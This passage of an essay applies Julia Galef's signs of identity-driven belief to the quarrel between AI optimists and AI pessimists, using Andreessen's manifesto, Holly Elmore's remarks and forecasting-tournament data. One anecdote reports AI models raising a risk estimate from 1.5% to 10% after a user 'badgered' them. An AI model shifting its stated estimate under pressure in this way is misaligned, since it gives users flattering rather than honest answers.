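Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has 1,000 strong beliefs and identifies with 300 of them. A sign that works fairly well might appear with 60% of those 300 beliefs and 20% of the other 700, which is 180 beliefs the person identifies with and 140 others. If you notice the sign, the chance that the person identifies with the belief rises from 30% to about 56% (180 out of 320).

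Suppose you notice a second sign that is just as reliable and independent of the first. Both signs appear with 108 of the identity-held beliefs and 28 of the others, so the chance that your belief is identity-held is now about 79%.

But the signs probably aren't independent. Someone who is angry is more likely both to use a righteous tone and to call people names, whatever made them angry. Suppose that, among cases that already show the first sign, the second appears in 80% of those where the belief is part of the person's identity and 60% of those where it isn't. Seeing both signs then raises the chance that the belief is part of their identity to only about 63%. If the second sign always came with the first, seeing it too wouldn't change the chance at all.

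A sign that is common among all beliefs is also weak evidence. If people said "I believe" about 70% of their identity-held beliefs and 55% of the rest, hearing the phrase would raise the chance that a belief was identity-held from 30% to just 35%. The signs are also less reliable when few beliefs are identity-held to begin with. If a person identified with only 5% of their beliefs, a sign about three times as common among those beliefs as among the rest would raise the chance to about 14%, so most of the beliefs it flagged would not be part of the person's identity. The signs therefore deserve more weight in an argument about religion, where people are more likely to identify with their beliefs, than in one about the best route to the airport.

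Each of these figures is the chance that the person identifies with the belief, not the chance that they have reasoned badly about it. The nine-point gap suggests that many people read evidence correctly even when it goes against their side.

### Soldiers without signs, and partisans who are right

With the same invented numbers, 120 identity-held beliefs don't show the first sign. If you don't see the sign, your estimate that a belief is identity-held should fall from 30% to about 18%, which is still well above zero.

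People can also be in soldier mindset for reasons that have little to do with identity. Galef lists six things it gives people: comfort, self-esteem, morale, persuasion, image and belonging. A man who finds a lump and tells himself it's nothing, for example, wants comfort. He isn't proud of his opinion about the lump and has no rival group to insult, so he could check himself honestly for all eight signs and find none.

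Galef also warns that being calm doesn't mean being fair. The Motte reproduces her example of the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who was asked about the accusations against his friend Jeffrey Epstein. Krauss answered that as a scientist he judged things on empirical evidence, and that he had only seen women aged 19 to 23 around Epstein, so he would believe Epstein over other people. Galef replies that he simply trusted his friend more than the women who accused him or the investigators who confirmed their accusations. Krauss's answer contains no epithets or gatekeeping, and he sounds more like a scout than most people do when a friend is in trouble.

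People can also identify with a belief that is true. In the survey Galef cites, nearly all the most knowledgeable liberals thought that humans were causing global warming, and they were right, even if some thought so mainly because their friends did. Wanting to defend a side sometimes even helps people reason well. In Kahan's experiment, numerate people did the arithmetic most reliably when they disliked the answer the shortcut gave.

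## How do the signs apply to the dispute between AI optimists and "doomers"?

AI optimists expect advanced AI to go well and usually want companies to build it quickly. AI pessimists, often called "doomers", think a catastrophe is likely enough that preventing it should dominate policy. Galef wrote her list for beliefs in general, so the examples below of how it applies to each camp aren't hers.

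By late 2026 much of the dispute had moved to Washington. PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development until it's safe, used to protest outside company offices in San Francisco. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, told podcast host Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that it now focuses on helping voters talk to their representatives. On the other side, Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan and a well-known sceptic of AI regulation, had joined OpenAI.

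The two labels fit some people badly, and you can't tell from someone's forecast which side they will take. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and called AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat, but still thought most proposed regulation was premature. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of doom at about 70%, yet Elmore criticizes him for gushing about the AI models he uses.

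### The trouble with "doomer"

Critics of the word "doomer" have drawn on Graham's essay about identity. Someone who says "given what I've read, I think disaster is likely" has made a forecast, which they can revise. Calling that person a doomer makes the forecast sound like a character trait. The label also divides people into doomers and non-doomers, and gives each group a reason to look down on the other. Opponents use the word more than the people it describes do, and it sounds like "boomer", which young people use to dismiss their elders. Some people reserve it for those who put the chance of disaster above 80% or so, while others use it more loosely.

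The critics suggest "AI pessimist" for people who expect a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for people who think the outcome could be bad enough to worry about. Better still, you could spell out what you mean, as in "people who think doom is at least 80% likely". The extra words may help by making it slightly harder to talk about people instead of arguments.

Even a polite label can become a team name, and neutral ones are hard to find. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an "identity-based conflict" between two other groups, those concerned about present harms such as bias and those concerned about losing control of future systems. Calling the first group's concerns "near term" makes them sound short-sighted, while "long term" flatters the second group. Using "safety" only for the second group's work implies that bias isn't a safety problem for the people it hurts.

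Some pessimists don't mind the hostile label "doomer". Shapira calls his show *Doom Debates* and uses a jingle to ask guests for their "P(Doom)", their probability of catastrophe. Joking about the word makes it somewhat less insulting, but the pessimists who embrace it are still a group.

### The signs in what each side has written and said

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known optimist text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in its roughly 5,200 words. Some of these still make sense if you replace "believe" with "think", such as the claim that more technology can solve any material problem, but "We believe in greatness" doesn't. Andreessen (2023) begins by telling readers that they are being lied to about technology and calls on them to "raise the technology flag". He thus invites them to feel embattled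 and proud within the first page, and Galef uses the same image of a flag for an identity held too tightly.

Andreessen's tone is most righteous where he writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He also gives a list of "patron saints" in place of endnotes. Under the heading "The Enemy" he writes "We have enemies", then explains that these are bad ideas, not bad people, and includes existential risk and tech ethics among them. Galef would approve of separating ideas from people, but Andreessen also describes the people who hold these ideas as "captured" and full of resentment, bitterness and rage.

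Manifestos are meant to rally people, which explains some of this. Andreessen also endorses free inquiry and quotes a line about preferring questions that can't be answered to answers that can't be questioned.

The pessimist examples come from Elmore. When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher worried about existential risk, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she posted one word, "Sellout". She called his long explanation "grade A cope", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, the introduction to an interview with her. She told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." That last remark is close to Galef's formula for gatekeeping, with "serious about safety" as the label.

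In an interview with Shapira in April 2026, Elmore called Ball a "traitor". Ball had said on another podcast that if he had to choose between the West Coast AI community usurping power from the US government and the government taking over the world, he would side with the West Coast. Elmore took this as support for a coup, while Shapira thought Ball might only have meant that private companies handle some things better than governments do. Elmore was accusing Ball of betraying elected government, not of deserting the pessimists. Shapira, not Elmore, used the word "enemy" in the interview, referring to the AI companies.

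Elmore has also acted on one of the signs by no longer taking replies on Twitter, because she was getting too heated and spending too much time there. The same rule might have helped the man in Galef's story who felt compelled to argue about feminism.

Andreessen and Elmore both explain their opponents by guessing at their private feelings. Andreessen attributes his opponents' views to resentment, and Elmore says she thinks Ball privately considers himself a phony. Shapira objected that a man with far too much confidence might behave exactly as Ball does. Anyone who uses Galef's signs to diagnose Andreessen or Elmore is making the same kind of guess.

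We also can't tell from these examples which camp has more of the signs. Andreessen was writing a manifesto, while most of Elmore's words come from tweets and a long conversation. Elmore is also at odds with much of her own side. She says Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, disliked her calling out company employees and told her he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement.

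### The same claims without the signs

Andreessen's sentences about slowing AI contain a claim that he could make without a creed or an accusation of murder:

> Slowing AI down would delay new treatments and safer cars. People who could have lived would die, and whoever chose the delay would share the blame.

This is still a serious moral charge, but it's easier to see that it lacks any estimate of how many people might die if AI developed too quickly. A reader can ask about that without first having to deny being a murderer.

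Elmore's sentence about Anthropic could become:

> People who join Anthropic to make AI safer probably do more to speed up dangerous AI than to prevent it.

A researcher at the company could answer this by pointing to something safety staff had changed, and Elmore could reply that the change was too small to matter. Elmore might object to the rewriting, though, because it leaves out her doubt that such people are sincere, which is a separate claim and much harder to check.

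To pass an ideological Turing test, Andreessen would have to argue for a pause so well that Elmore took him for a colleague. Elmore compares AI development to a speeding train with no brakes. She would stop the train first, and perhaps restart it later if it's going somewhere good. Andreessen would have to make that case without mentioning resentment or Communism, which he thinks many of his opponents' ideas come from.

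Elmore would have to explain taking a job at Anthropic in words that Carlsmith would accept as his own. He had written that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic has a significant probability of destroying humanity's future, so she couldn't say that he had overlooked the danger. She knows the usual argument that someone else will build the technology if more careful people don't. But she calls it "the Anthropic defense", after the Nuremberg defense of following orders, and that phrase would immediately reveal that she disagrees with it.

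### Groups built on a forecast

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby gave a reason to expect exaggerated claims from both optimists and doomers. In *Coalitional Instincts*, published by Edge, he argued that humans evolved to form coalitions because two can beat one and three can beat two. Members have to show loyalty, and ordinary truths don't show it because any honest person might say them. Exaggerated claims work better because outsiders have no reason to make them.

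Tooby thought groups united by factual claims would find it especially hard to revise their beliefs. Members of a political party united by belief in the supernatural can change their minds about economics or the climate without becoming bad members. If a shared scientific proposition unites a group, a member who questions the proposition is also questioning the group, and may lose friends and job offers as well as an identity. New evidence usually requires some revision, so such a group will eventually have to choose between accuracy and loyalty.

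The AI camps have this problem because they formed around forecasts. A Methodist who changes her mind about rent control can still go to the same church. A PauseAI organiser who decided that the risk of catastrophe was one in a million would have little reason to come to the next meeting, and her friends might all be there. An optimist working at a company racing to build AI would be in a similar position if he came to expect a catastrophe.

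In his essay, Tooby argues from evolution and doesn't measure how often such groups change their minds. Some of what he describes is also reasonable. People who stop believing in the danger should probably stop campaigning against it, and if they then lose touch with other campaigners, that isn't necessarily a punishment.

Yudkowsky's career is a partial counterexample. In 1999, Shapira recalls, Yudkowsky wrote that building superintelligence was the meaning of life. Yudkowsky then decided it had to be made safe first, and now he wants nobody to build it. Elmore thinks these changes were painful for his identity and took too long. However, an ordinary member who changes her mind may have to leave the group by herself, without a founder's ability to bring much of it along.

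People inside a group can also disagree about which opinions will hurt their standing. In a passage quoted in The Motte's review, Galef writes that she loses no "social points" for disagreeing with the consensus among effective altruists if she argues in good faith. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore describes fear in the same community of going against AI companies and losing "legitimacy". Both could be right, because Galef was writing about disagreement in general, before AI became so divisive there.

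### Does identity explain the disagreement?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on a particular threat, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100.

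The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, though it ran from June to October and paid them for persuading others. One participant suggested in the comments that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness", though he thought other causes mattered more. Others gave practical explanations. Feedback could take more than a week, by which time one forecaster had forgotten his own reasoning, and long comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions.

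People who forecast a higher risk from AI also tended to forecast higher risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Loyalty to an AI camp wouldn't obviously make anyone more afraid of a virus. A general view of how fragile the world is would explain the pattern better, and 80,000 Hours lists this among the differences between the groups, along with whether change tends to be gradual or abrupt. But a wider identity could also explain it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists worry about all three threats.

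The institute later scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

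A pessimist could quote only those figures. An optimist could quote another finding from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, that the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. Neither finding settles who was right about extinction, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The AI results give superforecasters a reason to expect faster progress, but they are weaker evidence about danger, since both groups already expected powerful AI this century.

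In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk into conclusions and premises. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified where each pair disagreed. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were over what causes what, and 26% were over forecasts. Values accounted for only 11%, though they made up nearly 17% of the premises.

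For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems protecting people from bad ones much as spam filters protect them from spam. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, and thinks a single failure could be final. They disagree mostly about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI and whether people would get a second chance after a failure.

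This makes the dispute look more open to evidence than a clash of moral values would be, but identity could still play a part. People defending a side also argue about causes, as the officers who condemned Dreyfus did. Koçak and colleagues note that they studied the reasons people gave, which may differ from the ones they hold privately. They worry that disagreements now based on forecasts could become conflicts of identity.

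Some people have publicly changed their positions. Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, in 2024. In 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, after the abilities of new "reasoning models" impressed him. The bills weren't identical, which may explain part of the change. He also remained sceptical of most AI regulation, so he could support SB 53 without joining the other side.

The economist Noah Smith changed his estimate more. In December 2025 he put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and he thinks he would have put the risk of civilisation collapsing at about 1% then. A few months later, he told Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* that the risk of one or the other was roughly 10%. He had seen AI agents carry out long tasks for their users, and now feared that somebody would tell one to make a deadly virus. He also named evidence that would lower his estimate,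 such as proof that these viruses are very hard to engineer or that agents are very hard to trick into helping.

Smith's 10% estimate is rough. He got it partly by questioning AI models that first answered 1.5% and, in his word, "badgering" them until they reached 10%. He still rejects Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone, and he told Shapira that the pessimists' record of influencing policy was "pathetic". So he accepted a much higher risk without becoming fond of the people who had warned about it.

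Two commentators are too few to show how often people change their minds, and neither was running a campaign that depended on his old view. The tournament is better evidence of stubbornness, but nobody checked the participants for Galef's signs or measured how much they identified with their forecasts. As with Kahan's partisans, different prior beliefs could have kept them from agreeing. Identity seems more likely to explain why the dispute is so bitter, and why some people can't leave it, than why it began. Thoughtful people could disagree about a technology with no close precedent even if none of them belonged to a camp.

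### Treating AI companies as opponents

Elmore would say that much of this misses the point, because if companies are endangering everyone, campaigners ought to treat them as opponents, and giving their staff the benefit of the doubt helps the companies carry on. She told Shapira that if she politely asks an Anthropic employee whether they have considered the risks, she gets a polished account of how long they have thought about them. She thinks shame might make them look at their motives, and that there may be no time to wait for events to prove her right.

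She has a point about opponents. AI companies do have interests that conflict with a pause, and so do employees who own shares in them. A trade union can treat an employer as an adversary during a strike and still read the company's accounts correctly. Her bluntness also affected at least one reader, who introduced her in *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. That reader had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, then saw "Sellout" and wondered whether that had been too forgiving.

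In a passage that The Motte quotes, Galef says that activists can hold an identity lightly and still choose disruption over cooperation, and that an effective activist judges case by case which will achieve more. She objects when activists choose disruption because it feels like what a loyal member would do. She also quotes the journalist Megan McArdle's warning that the better a message makes you feel about yourself, the less likely it is to convince anyone else.

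By that standard, PauseAI US's move from company offices to Congress looks like a choice made for impact, much like the Humane League's decision to stop picketing laboratories. The insults are harder to judge. Elmore admits that she sometimes writes with more anger than necessary and that she hasn't calculated the effect of everything she posts. A campaigner in her position could record what happens after each public attack, including whether the target leaves the company, whether colleagues become more or less willing to talk, and whether anyone outside the movement notices. If only people who already wanted a pause respond, calling a senator's office would probably be a better use of her time.
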